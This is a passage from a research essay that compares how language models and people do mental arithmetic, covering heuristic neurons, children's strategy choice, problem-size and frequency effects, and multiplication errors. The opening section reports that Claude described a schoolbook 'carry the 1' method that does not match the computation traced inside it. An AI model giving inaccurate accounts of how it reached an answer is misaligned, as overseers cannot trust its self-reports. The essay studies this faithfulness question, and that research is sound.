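Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had reached 95. Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The team traced the answer in this conversation too, and found the same rough path and last-digit path as before. Of the steps Claude described, only adding 6 and 9 has a clear counterpart in what the team found.

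Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that Claude's explanation is inaccurate because Claude learns to explain sums by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do them in its head without such guidance. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model produces its explanation in a separate computation, after the answer is already in the text. That computation may reconstruct a plausible method from the answer alone, or it may use information about the real method without mentioning it, and the written explanation doesn't show which. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude produced the number 95, but not how it produced the explanation, so their result shows that the explanation was inaccurate but not what Claude used to write it.

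Even an accurate report would not show that Claude was describing its internal state. For a description to count as introspection, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires that the internal state cause it without passing through text the model has already produced. Claude could correctly say that it looked up 6 + 9 just by reading the problem again. A better test would be to suppress Claude's internal representation of the final 6, so that it answers 98, and then ask for an explanation. If Claude described adding 9 and 9, its report would probably depend on its internal state. If it tried to get 98 from 6 and 9, it would probably be working backwards from the text. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) explores whether training could make such reports more faithful.

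Psychologists rely heavily on people's reports of how they did a sum. For *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems*, two judges sorted children's descriptions into categories such as recalling the answer, breaking the problem into parts from left to right, or working from right to left as taught at school. The judges agreed on 97% of the problems. Their agreement shows that the descriptions were clear, but children could clearly describe a method they had not used.

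There is better evidence that adults' reports of their methods are informative. *Strategies, debates, and adversarial collaboration in working memory* describes experiments in which people checked sums such as 7 + 4 = 12, sometimes while doing a second task or repeating words aloud. With these added demands, fewer people reported counting and more reported recalling the answer. Repeating words aloud disrupts the silent speech that people usually use to count in their heads, so this is the shift one would expect if they had changed their method.

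People may still be wrong about methods that are fast and automatic. In *Give or Take*, adults reported recalling the answer for 63% of additions and counting for 24%. But Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting*, defend the view that adults may solve small single-digit sums by very rapid counting, in which case some of what feels like recall is counting. Chen and Campbell reviewed the evidence in 2018 and saw no reason to give up the usual view that adults remember these answers.

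People can also sincerely explain things that did not happen. In experiments on choice blindness, researchers secretly swap the item a person has chosen for another, and many people then give reasons for choosing the item they did not pick. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a related experiment with a brain-computer interface, in which people's reports of their decisions depended on both internal evidence and feedback from the experimenters. False feedback had more influence when the internal evidence was weak, and people could be highly confident in incorrect reports.

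Someone who says they carried the 1 may therefore be wrong, especially if they solved the sum too quickly to notice how. But people's reports do change when one method becomes harder to use. Lindsey and colleagues did not test whether Claude's reports change in a similar way, since they describe only a single exchange with it.

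## Many strategies: heuristic neurons and children's arithmetic

Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add 36 and 59 along two main paths, and GPT-J may add by rotating representations of numbers around circles. In a less tidy account, Nikankin and colleagues argue that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules, none of which could solve a problem alone. Children also have several ways to do the same sum, so models and children may seem alike in this respect.

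### From 226 − 68 to 158

The arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B accounts for almost all of the model's performance on problems it gets right (a faithfulness of 0.96), and it still works well with only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers. Nikankin and colleagues recorded which pairs of numbers up to 300 activated each of these neurons, and which answers' logits the neuron raised. One neuron in layer 24 is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, it therefore raises the logit of the correct answer, 158, along with those of 30 other numbers.

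Other neurons narrow this down. If a_n is the activation of neuron n, and v_n(r) is how much the neuron's fixed vector raises the answer r, the neurons together contribute

score(r) = Σ a_n · v_n(r)

Suppose that some neurons raise the scores of even numbers, others raise the scores of numbers that leave 3 when divided by 5, and others raise the scores of numbers that leave 2 when divided by 3. Between 150 and 180, only 158, 168 and 178 meet the first two conditions, and only 158 also meets the third. No single neuron has to be decisive, because many small increases can add up to a clearly higher score for 158.

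Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers. A neuron that is active when the first number is even cannot settle whether the answer is even, because that also depends on the second number. Nikankin and colleagues call this an indirect heuristic, which often supplies information to later layers. A direct heuristic raises suitable answers itself. They sorted both kinds into five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example |
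|---|---|---|
| Range | A number or the result lies in an interval | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number or the result leaves a certain remainder | The first number is even |
| Digit pattern | A number or the result has certain digits in certain places | 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units, as in 142 |
| Equal operands | Both numbers are the same | 68 − 68, where the neuron raises 0 |
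| Several results | A division has one of two to four results | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

To classify the neurons, the team compared each one with a long list of patterns. For a pattern that fits k problems, they took the k problems on which the neuron was most active or, for direct heuristics, the k whose correct answers it promoted most. They counted the neuron as a match if at least 60% of these problems fitted the pattern. By this test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation matched some type of heuristic.

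The 60% threshold is stricter for some patterns than for others. About 10% of problems have a second number between 150 and 180, so an unrelated neuron would score about 10% on that pattern. But half of all problems have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would score about 50% on parity, not far below the threshold. Still, the types seem fairly stable. Naganna and colleagues found that the neurons shared by symbols, code and word problems belonged to much the same types in all three formats. The 91% is good evidence that most of these neurons respond to something simple, but it doesn't show that every label is accurate.

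### Removing the heuristics

Ablation provides stronger evidence. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues chose 100 problems that fitted it and 100 that did not, all of which Llama3-8B had solved correctly. They then switched off every neuron labelled with that heuristic. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and generally fell less on the others. The model still solved most of the fitting problems, partly because other heuristics also contributed to the right answers.

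In a second experiment, the researchers used each problem's numbers and correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then switched off the neurons that best matched those heuristics. Accuracy fell far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not apply. The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem depends on, despite their inaccuracies.

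The account explains mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more applicable heuristic neurons on average, so the model did not fail for lack of them. The neurons raised the right answer's score only slightly less on those problems, and this comparison leaves out how much they raised the scores of wrong answers. If the right answer is 158, the model will still answer 168 whenever 168 has the higher score.

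To study how heuristics develop, the team used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from 23,000 to 143,000 training steps. The final set of heuristic neurons formed gradually. At the earlier stages, neurons that would keep their roles to the end made 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution, on average. At every stage, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics applied to the problem brought accuracy close to zero, so the model had no other mechanism that could do the arithmetic without them. However, Pythia was already good at arithmetic after 23,000 steps, and it may have used a different mechanism before that.

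### Several methods in the same child

*Materials count*, a study of early addition, describes four main methods. To solve 4 + 3 by counting all, a child counts to 4, counts to 3, and then counts from 1 to 7. A child who counts on starts from 4 and says "5, 6, 7". Decomposition breaks a problem into easier steps, such as solving 4 + 7 by adding 4 + 6 and then adding 1. With retrieval, the child remembers the answer.

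*Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988) reports that children used five methods to add, and that most children used at least three. For years, many psychologists had thought that first and second graders all added in the same way, described by the "min model". In this model, children count on from the larger number, so 3 + 6 becomes "6, 7, 8, 9", and the time they take rises in a straight line with the smaller number. Studies in Europe and North America had found this pattern. Siegler's average times fitted it too, but when he asked children how they had solved each problem, they reported counting on from the larger number on only 36% of trials.

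Averaging can easily hide such a mixture. Suppose that children count on from the larger number in a share p of trials, which takes t + cm seconds when the smaller number is m. In the other trials they remember the answer, which takes u seconds. The average time is

p(t + cm) + (1 − p)u

This is still a straight line in m, but its slope is pc instead of c. If p is 0.36, a researcher who assumes that children always count on will conclude that they count almost three times as fast as they really do.

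Siegler then grouped the trials by the method children reported using. The min model explained 86% of the variation in times when children said they had counted on from the larger number, but less than 40% for every other method. If the reports had been unrelated to what the children did, the model should have fitted all the groups about equally well.

Each child also mixes strategies. Siegler and Campbell note that a child often uses one strategy and then another a few minutes later. Children who learn a better method often go back to older ones for a while, as Science News' *Learning in Waves* reports from about 50 studies that followed learning closely. Siegler's overlapping waves theory describes development as a gradual change in how often children use each method. In *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, Lemaire and Brun found that third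 and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34 + 68, and that individual fifth graders used more of them than third graders did.

### How a child might choose

Siegler and his colleagues built a computer simulation to explain how children choose between methods. Each method s has a strength on a given problem, based on how fast and accurate it has been on that problem and on problems in general. The simulation picks a method with probability

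P(s) = strength(s) / total strength of all methods

If the simulation picks retrieval rather than counting, it draws one of the answers associated with the problem, favoring those with stronger associations. For 2 + 1, it draws 3 about 80% of the time. It gives the answer only if the association is stronger than a set threshold, and otherwise picks a method again. The simulation therefore tends to retrieve answers to familiar problems and count for unfamiliar ones, without estimating how hard a problem is.

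This mechanism can explain why kindergarteners and first graders count on from the larger number much more often for 9 + 1 than for 5 + 5. Counting on reduces the number of counts from ten to one for 9 + 1, but only from ten to five for 5 + 5. Young children also count more slowly and make more errors per count when they start from a number other than one. The simulation learns from its own results that counting from one can be the better choice for 5 + 5.

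The first version could not invent methods, so Siegler and Eric Jenkins studied how children invent them. They found nine four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing how to count on from the larger number, and gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions. Seven of the nine discovered the method. Introducing problems such as 24 + 3, which are tedious to solve by counting from one, raised the share of counting trials on which children used the method from 15% to 65% within two sessions. The share stayed high when easier problems returned.

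A later simulation by Shrager and Siegler, *SCADS* (1998), discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order and without trial and error. This shows that fairly simple processes can produce such behaviour, but other processes might too.

### Adults, and doubts about reports

Adults also use a mixture of methods, although theories of simple addition long assumed that they always remember the answer. *Selection of procedures in mental addition* (LeFevre, Sadesky and Bisanz, 1996) found that adults take longer on larger sums mainly because they more often use methods other than remembering when the total is above 10. According to *Give or Take*, adults in that study reported remembering the answer on 71% of one-digit problems. In *Give or Take*'s own experiment, the share was about 63% for additions and 64% for subtractions. About 10% of the reports for each operation described transforming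 the problem, for example by turning 6 + 7 into 6 + 6 + 1.

All these percentages depend on people noticing what they do. Some children in Siegler and Jenkins's study said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number. Researchers can check for such errors in young children by watching and listening. In *The influence of home environmental factors on kindergarten children’s addition strategy use*, the experimenters went by their own observations when these conflicted with a child's explanation. But when they saw no strategy, they relied on the explanation and recorded "I guessed" and "I used my brain" as retrieval. Adults rarely count aloud, so researchers can't check this way for the very rapid counting that Thevenot and Barrouillet suspect.

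Still, reports are useful when researchers check them against other evidence. In *Third graders’ verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, the reports of 106 Dutch children were largely consistent with known patterns in response times, accuracy and errors. Siegler's timing results are also evidence that the reports weren't invented. It is less certain exactly how often people retrieve answers from memory than that they use several methods.

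### One method at a time, or many votes at once

Children have several strategies for solving a sum, and models have several kinds of heuristic. In both, which ones are used depends on the problem and changes with learning. But a strategy and a heuristic are different kinds of thing, so these similarities don't show that models do arithmetic much as children do. Counting on is a complete method, and a child who does it correctly gets the right answer without using another strategy. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 leaves 31 possible answers, so a model could not determine the answer from it alone.

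The two also combine differently. If a child chooses one method s for each problem, the probability of an answer r is a weighted average over methods:

P(r) = Σ P(s) · P(r | s)

A child who is right 90% of the time when counting and 70% when remembering will be right between 70% and 90% of the time overall. In a model, the heuristics' contributions to the logits add up before the model turns them into probabilities. If we consider only those contributions,

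P(r) ∝ exp(Σ a_n · v_n(r))

Adding logits means multiplying probabilities, so each heuristic can help rule out answers that the others do not. Together, the heuristics can be right far more often than any one of them, whereas an average over methods can never do better than the best method.

A child given the same problem twice may count the first time and remember the answer the second, whereas a model given exactly the same text activates the same neurons to the same degree, apart from tiny numerical differences. If the model's answers differ, it is usually because the program that runs it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities.

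Children sometimes use more than one method on the same problem. Decomposition, for example, can involve remembering 4 + 6 = 10 and then counting one more. *Children's Strategy Choices on Complex Subtraction Problems* included mixtures of procedures on the same problem in its category "other". When a child counted one way on their fingers and another way aloud, the kindergarten study recorded only the more advanced method, which can make children look more consistent than they are. But when a child breaks up a sum, each step starts from the previous result, whereas in a model hundreds of neurons contribute to the same answer, many of them at the same time within a layer.

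Retrieval in Siegler's simulation is a closer match, because it chooses among several possible answers and usually picks one with a stronger association. But each association belongs to one problem, such as 2 + 1, while the range neuron in Llama3-8B responds to thousands of subtractions.

Children and Pythia learn arithmetic in only loosely similar ways. Children's strategies and Pythia's heuristics both change gradually, and some become less important. But children come to rely on different complete methods, while Pythia builds up a larger set of partial rules that it uses together. Children and these models are alike only at a very general level, in that neither use a single procedure for all problems.

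### Heuristics and circles

Researchers often present the bag of heuristics as a rival to the view that models add by rotating circles. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) puts the Clock algorithm in an algorithmic camp and the bag of heuristics in an opposing one. It lists the waves in GPT-2-XL with the heuristics, but the Clock algorithm also uses waves, so the boundary between the camps is not very clear.

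Part of the disagreement disappears at the level of single neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the input to each important neuron in GPT-J as a sum of waves and straight lines. Take a neuron whose input is a wave with period 5 that peaks at results such as 158:

x = cos(72° × (result − 158))

The neuron's input is 1 for results that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, 0.31 for those that leave 2 or 4, and −0.81 for the rest. If the neuron switches on only when its input is above 0.5, it responds to just one remainder, and Nikankin and colleagues would call it a remainder heuristic. Five such neurons, one for each remainder, could mark a position on a circle.

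A neuron needs more than a single wave to respond to only one range of results. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 is above 0.58 for results from 150 to 180, but also for results from 50 to 80 and from 250 to 280. To respond only to results from 150 to 180, the neuron must also receive information about overall size, which could come from the straight lines in Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula.

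In the circular account, too, each component supplies only part of the evidence for an answer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a small network that adds modulo 113. As in GPT-2-XL, no single wave determines the answer, so the network has to combine slow and fast waves, much as Llama3-8B combines ranges and remainders.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest another way to organize the heuristics, which may be parts of circuits for separate digits. In Llama 3 8B, they found a neuron for even results in the group of neurons that works on the units digit, and a neuron for results from 900 to 999 in the group for the hundreds digit. Their check was small and informal, though, and some heuristics don't fit. A result's remainder after division by 3 depends on every digit, and whether it falls in the range from 150 to 180 depends on both the hundreds and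 the tens.

Remainder heuristics and circular codes are probably two descriptions of largely the same addition neurons. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and both found that about 1% of the neurons do most of the computation. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, each with its own period, also fit both descriptions. Confirming how far the descriptions overlap would require a neuron-by-neuron comparison in one model.

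The accounts still differ on how regular the computation is. If models rotate circles, a neuron for one remainder should respond to every pair of numbers that produces it. If they have memorised separate rules, the neuron may miss some pairs. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons that did not respond to some problems that fitted their pattern. But a circular code with errors could also produce such gaps, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods in a model.

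Irregular rules can also combine into a reliable method. A complete set of rules for remainders and ranges would give the right answer to every sum within its limits, whether we called it an algorithm or a lookup table. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which studies comparisons of quantities with units, likewise notes that heuristics and exact computation may coexist in one model.

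For multiplication and division, the heuristic account has more support than the helix account. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristic neurons for all four operations, although any two operations shared on average only 54% of their important neurons. The helix in GPT-J was less successful for multiplication and division than for addition and subtraction.

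## Practice, exposure and the difficulty of larger problems

Most people answer 2 + 3 faster than 8 + 7. This is an example of the problem-size effect, in which people are slower and less accurate on simple problems when the numbers are larger. Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016), in *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, gave 90 students in Geneva every addition from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. The table shows the average response times in milliseconds.

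| Size of the sum | Two different numbers | Same number twice |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 921 | 781 |
| Above 10 | 1,450 | 892 |

The students made mistakes on 0.7% of the small sums and 4.8% of the large ones. Problems with the same number twice, which psychologists call ties, get only slightly harder as the numbers get larger. The students took 842 milliseconds for 6 + 6 and 1,613 for 6 + 7.

Multiplication has the same pattern and one more exception. Zimmerman, Shalom and colleagues (2016), in *Arithmetic on Your Phone*, collected answers from 513 users of a game, most of them in Argentina. For a × b, their times in milliseconds roughly followed

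different numbers: RT = 2406 + 35.0 · ab

ties: RT = 2139 + 10.5 · a²

These times, which include typing the answer, are about 4.4 seconds for 7 × 8 and 2.7 seconds for 7 × 7. Users were also 319 milliseconds faster on problems with a 5 than expected from the size of the numbers.

Larger sums take longer partly because people change methods, as LeFevre and colleagues found. Leaving out ties, the Geneva students reported remembering the answer to 80% of the small sums but only 24% of the large ones. The change of method can't be the whole explanation, because they reported remembering equally often (85%) when the answer was 3 and when it was 10, yet took 756 milliseconds for the first and 960 for the second.

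### Practice and interference

Children may get less practice with large problems. Ashcraft and Christy (1995), in *The Frequency of Arithmetic Facts in Elementary Texts*, counted simple additions and multiplications in schoolbooks for grades 1 to 6. Problems with numbers above 5 appeared at most half as often as those with numbers from 2 to 5. If each encounter strengthens the memory of an answer, people should recall answers to large problems more slowly. However, problems with a 0 or a 1 were also fairly rare in the books, yet adults are fast at adding 1. They may use a rule for such problems, such as naming the next number when adding 1.

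Textbook counts can't separate the effects of practice and size, because the rarer problems are also the larger ones. Comparing 4 × 9 with 9 × 4 is cleaner, since both have the same size and answer. Multiplication tables in mainland China typically include only 4 × 9. According to Zimmerman and colleagues, earlier studies found that people there are faster when the smaller number comes first, whereas the users of the game were 45 milliseconds faster when the larger number did. Exposure therefore seems to matter even when size is constant, though people who learned only 4 × 9 may lose time by reversing 9 × 4.

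Large problems may also suffer more interference from similar ones. In a model that Jamie Campbell published in 1995, a problem activates its neighbours as well as itself, and they compete until one wins. How strongly two answers compete depends partly on how close they are in magnitude, which the model calculates as

log( L / (L − S) )

where L is the larger answer and S the smaller. This is the function that Moyer and Landauer used for comparing digits. It gives 1.8 for 5 and 6 but 2.8 for 15 and 16, so larger answers face stronger competition. For multiplication, Verguts and Fias proposed in 2005 that neighbouring products help each other if they share a tens or units digit. The 42 of 6 × 7 would support the 48 of 6 × 8, while the 54 of 6 × 9 would get in its way. Zimmerman and colleagues regard this model as one of the better explanations of the size effect and its exceptions.

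*Why is 9+7 harder than 2+3?* (Zbrodoff, 1995) separated the effects of practice from interference between similar problems by using alphabet arithmetic, which was new to participants. In this task, A + 2 = C because C comes two letters after A. Zbrodoff could therefore control how often people met each problem and how similar the problems were. Early in practice, differences in frequency were enough to explain why problems with larger numbers were harder. Once people had stopped improving, neither frequency nor similarity alone could explain the difference, but larger problems were still substantially harder when Zbrodoff varied both. So practice and interference probably work together, at least for facts that adults learn in a laboratory.

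### Are adults still counting?

Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested a different cause in 2013. They asked adults to add numbers from 1 to 4 and found that, excluding ties such as 2 + 2, response times rose by about 20 milliseconds for each increase of 1 in the answer. They doubted that frequency could explain this, because people recognise a very common word only about 15 milliseconds faster than one 50 times rarer, whereas 2 + 4 took over 90 milliseconds longer than 2 + 1. The comparison is indirect, since recognising a word is a different task from adding.

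On their account, an adult solves 3 + 2 by moving three steps and then two along a mental sequence of numbers, so fast that it feels like remembering. The procedure works only for numbers up to 4, because people can't hold more than four items in attention at once. Uittenhove and colleagues tested this on 51 students who said they had remembered the answers to all these very small sums. Their response times rose by 47 milliseconds per unit for the very small sums, and not at all for the other sums up to 10, apart from ties and sums with a 1.

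Chen and Campbell (2017), in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, objected that these students were 48 milliseconds faster on 1 + 4 than on 2 + 3, although both should take five steps. They also found that times kept rising up to an answer of 8, with no break where the numbers exceed 4. A simulation of Campbell's interference model, which does no counting, closely matched the times for the very small sums (a correlation of 0.96). Thevenot and Barrouillet replied that this model also predicts a size effect for the other small sums, where the students showed none. They also argued that Chen and Campbell had removed the break at 4 by excluding answers of 9 and 10.

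The response times fit both accounts imperfectly, so evidence from practice is more useful. In alphabet arithmetic, where people do count, practising B + 3 also makes them faster at B + 2. Campbell and Chen's *No Transfer of Training in Simple Addition* found no such benefit with numbers: practising 4 + 3 didn't make people faster at 4 + 2 or 4 + 1. They still had room to improve, since people do get faster at sums such as 4 + 1 when they repeat them. Baroody, in *A Commentary on Chen and Campbell (2017)*, argues that the evidence for recall is still ambiguous. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, an imaging study, supports the counting account. It found that a parietal region responds more to the size of very small sums as children get older, as it might if counting were becoming automatic. Recall is still the likelier explanation for most small sums,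 mainly because practice didn't transfer between them.

### Common numbers in the training text

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, appear to have been the first to measure how a language model's arithmetic depends on the frequency of numbers in its training text. They used GPT-J and two smaller models, whose training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile, is public. The first number in each problem was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first number, they counted how often it appeared in the Pile and measured the model's average accuracy over many second numbers. Their performance gap is

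Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

They also calculated it for pairs of numbers that appear within five words of each other. The table gives GPT-J's results when the prompt contained two solved examples. Gaps are in percentage points.

| | Overall accuracy | Gap by first number | Gap by both numbers | Gap by first number and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 88.2% | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
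| Multiplication | 35.9% | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |

Even the "rare" numbers appeared millions of times in GPT-J's training text, so the model had been trained on them. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that researchers should not credit a model with reasoning until they have checked its performance against its training text. They made no causal claim and acknowledged that other factors might explain the correlation.

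The most obvious alternative explanation to frequency is size. The most frequent 10% contains only about ten numbers, probably small or round ones, and multiplying by 2 or 10 is easy however often someone has seen it. Cacioli's counts of web text also showed that larger numbers are rarer. If every number followed that trend exactly, no statistical analysis could separate frequency from size, so the evidence has to come from numbers that are unusually common for their size. GPT-J was over 20 points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23, a gap that size can hardly explain. But 24 has many more divisors than 23, and its multiples are always even, so it may be easier for other reasons. Comparing many such pairs would be more convincing.

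The effect also disappears when a task is easy enough. GPT-J converted decades into years perfectly after 16 examples, since it only had to add a zero. Baeumel and colleagues found that the newer models Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 were 98.5–100% accurate on three-digit additions without carries, so their accuracy could hardly differ between common and rare numbers. A model could still be less confident about rarer numbers.

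Later studies of public training text have mostly looked at other tasks. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) compares OLMo 2 with Dolma, a public corpus closely tied to its training, on facts about named entities. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) counts how often numbers appear in Dolma and tests whether models' probabilities match the quantities in a prompt, such as 50 blue marbles and 84 red ones. When one number was much more common than the other, base models tended to do worse and models trained to follow instructions better. Most of this evidence is also approximate, because the developers of the tested models had not published their training data.

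### Larger numbers in word problems

Number size can also distort tests of reasoning. In 2025, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school word problems from a well-known test and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. All 25 models tended to do worse on the new versions, which the researchers took as a sign that the models couldn't really reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. They also found that the numbers in the new versions were larger overall.

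To measure the effect of these larger numbers, they gave each question a score

γ = Σ log₁₀ n

where the sum covers every whole number written in digits. A question with 12, 30 and 250 scores about 5, and changing the 30 to 300 adds 1. With the original prompt, a higher score predicted lower accuracy in four of the eight models. Taking γ into account made the difference between old and new versions insignificant in three of these, and in one other model.

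When Długosz and colleagues asked for a Python program and ran it to get the answer, γ no longer had a significant effect in any of the eight. This suggests larger numbers mainly made the calculations harder, not the problems harder to understand. But γ combines several causes, since larger numbers are rarer, have more digits and often take more tokens. The models were also fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Because they wrote out their steps, the result provides little evidence about single-pass arithmetic.

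Length alone can make addition harder for a model. Zhu and colleagues saw the accuracy of Mistral-7B and the Llama-2 models fall sharply on six-digit additions. Almost all six-digit numbers are rare, but they also give a model more digits to get wrong. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) concludes that Gemma 2 2B has not learned one general rule for additions of different lengths. The lack of such a rule would also make its accuracy depend on length.

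### Equal exposure in a small model

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by choosing the training data themselves. In *Arithmetic with Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023) trained a tiny transformer with 701,000 parameters on binary sums of numbers from 0 to 127. They wrote every number with seven digits and trained on three quarters of the 16,384 possible problems, each equally often. The network learned the training sums in fewer than 50 passes through the data and eventually got all the held-out sums right too. With frequency and length held constant, larger sums were no harder once training was complete, though they may have taken longer to learn.

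Maltoni and Ferrara also trained the same network on the same problems with random answers, which it could learn only by memorising them. After 1,000 passes, it had learned 87.8% of these answers. For this network, memorising thousands of unrelated answers was much harder than finding a pattern that also worked for new sums.

Training a language model on invented facts is a closer counterpart to alphabet arithmetic. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) describes such a method for arithmetic and says that experimenters must control for the effects of number frequency and tokenisation. *Nothing from Something* (2026) replaced the digits and signs with new tokens in Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1B, so the models could not rely on sums they had already seen, and then tested whether they could generalise to zero. Neither did better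 than the smaller models in the study, so their earlier training on text gave them no visible advantage.

### Why frequency doesn't imply lookup

A frequency effect is what one would expect if a model memorised answers, but it is also what one would expect if the model calculated them. Suppose that a model never stores a whole problem, and that it gets a × b right only if it represents both numbers well enough:

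P(correct) = q(a) · q(b)

If q is 0.95 for a common first number, 0.6 for a rare one and 0.9 for the second number, accuracy is 86% when the first number is common and 54% when it is rare. The gap is over 30 points even though this model has memorised no products.

Real models could work similarly. Nikankin and colleagues found neurons in GPT-J that respond to a simple pattern in many problems, and training on common numbers could make those neurons more reliable for those numbers. Razeghi and colleagues found the large gaps in GPT-J too, so a network's accuracy can depend on how often numbers appear in training even when it uses the same neurons for many problems.

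In people, practice can strengthen the memory of an answer, but it can also make counting faster. Someone who is quicker at familiar sums may therefore be recalling the answers more easily or counting faster, and their speed alone doesn't show which.

If frequency affects both people and models, a shared problem-size effect is weaker evidence that they calculate alike. People write small numbers more often than large ones, in schoolbooks and on the web, so two different kinds of learner could both become better at small problems. A test for memorisation should vary how often a model sees a complete problem, such as 47 + 38 = 85, while keeping the frequencies of 47, 38 and 85 the same. The model has probably memorised the sum if extra copies improve its performance only on that sum, but has probably learned something more general if they also improve its performance on 47 + 39.

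## Errors in multiplication

When adults have to answer quickly, they sometimes get single-digit problems such as 6 × 8 wrong, usually by giving the answer to a similar problem. Psychologists classify wrong answers by how they relate to the original problem.

| Class | Wrong answers to 6 × 8 | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Operand-related | 42, 54, 40, 56 | Problems that share a factor, such as 6 × 7 |
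| Table-related | 45, 63 | Problems in the tables that share neither factor |
| Operation | 14 | 6 + 8 |
| Outside the tables | 46, 47 | No product of two numbers from 2 to 9 |

The classes overlap a little, since 14 is also 2 × 7. The answer 49 looks like an off-by-one error but counts as table-related because it is 7 × 7.

In 1985, Jamie Campbell and D. J. Graham tested 60 adults on the problems from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9, and 7.65% of the answers were wrong. In *Dynamics of Arithmetic*, Dallaway (1994) classed 79.1% of these errors as operand-related, 13.5% as table-related and 7.4% as outside the tables. About 1.7% of the errors, already counted in these classes, were also operation errors. In roughly three quarters of the operand-related errors, the answer was correct for a problem with one factor changed by no more than 2.

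Some operand-related errors would occur even if people picked wrong products at random. For 6 × 8, 13 of the 30 wrong products in the tables (43%) belong to the 6 or 8 times table. But 85% of the wrong products that Campbell and Graham's participants gave were operand-related.

This class is also the largest in later studies, although the figures depend on how each study defines the classes. *A Model for Associative Multiplication* (Christianson and Becker) summarises data from Girelli and colleagues (1996), in which 66.4% of errors were operand-related, 20.0% were within 10% of the right answer, and only 3.9% were table-related. The extra class for close answers may partly explain the difference, because 45 and 49 are both within 10% of 48. In the phone game that Zimmerman and colleagues studied, 43% of errors were answers to one of the four nearest problems, which for 6 × 8 are 5 × 8, 7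 × 8, 6 × 7 and 6 × 9. Harley (1991) included problems with 0, and about 11% of all errors were of the form 0 × 7 = 7.

The digits of the answer matter too. *Related consistent lures increase the judgment of multiplication facts* reports that 44 adults made operand-related errors with the right tens digit more often than with the wrong one. By that pattern, 42 should be a more common wrong answer to 6 × 8 than 54. Domahs, Domahs and colleagues (2007), in *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic*, found a similar effect when people only had to judge whether an equation was true. False equations such as 8 × 4 = 36 were harder to reject than those such as 8 × 4 = 28, though both answers are 4 away from 32.

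### How answers compete

Campbell and Graham explained these errors with their network-interference model. When someone sees 6 × 8, a node for 6 activates every product in the 6 times table, and a node for 8 does the same for the 8 times table. Both nodes activate the answer, 48, but they also both activate 24, which is 6 × 4 and 3 × 8. The model therefore includes a node for the whole problem, which adds activation to 48, and other nodes that add activation to products of roughly the right size. When wrong products are also strongly activated, people take longer to answer and sometimes give one of those products instead.

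The model also assumes that people learn some wrong associations. If a child practises 6 × 7 and then 6 × 8 in the same lesson, 42 may still be active and become linked to the second problem. This is plausible, but Dallaway notes that critics found no evidence for the assumption about lessons. The 1985 model was only a sketch and had no rules for how activation spreads. It could not explain an answer of 47, because every answer node stood for a product in the tables.

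Operand-related errors don't by themselves show that people retrieve answers from memory. Someone who works out 8 × 6 by adding 6s and loses count by one will also answer 42 or 54. Siegler's simulation of children makes many of its errors this way. It makes others through slips in adding, which tend to give answers such as 47 or 49. McCloskey, Harley and Sokol objected in 1991 that, across the multiplication tables, answers that are off by one fall outside the tables twice as often as they match another product, whereas adults make nearly twice as many errors inside the tables as outside them. This objection applies to slips in adding rather than to losing count, but adults usually answer in about a second, which leaves little time to add eight 6s.

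### Networks that learned the tables

Around 1990, several groups trained small neural networks on the multiplication tables to see whether the networks would make the same kinds of errors as people. James Anderson and colleagues developed the brain-state-in-a-box model, a network that settles into one of its stored states. It learned only 32 to 34 problems and got about 70% of them right. For 8 × 4, it answered 24 or 28 but never 32. Adults who say 28 usually know the right answer, so a good model should slip occasionally rather than get the same problem wrong every time.

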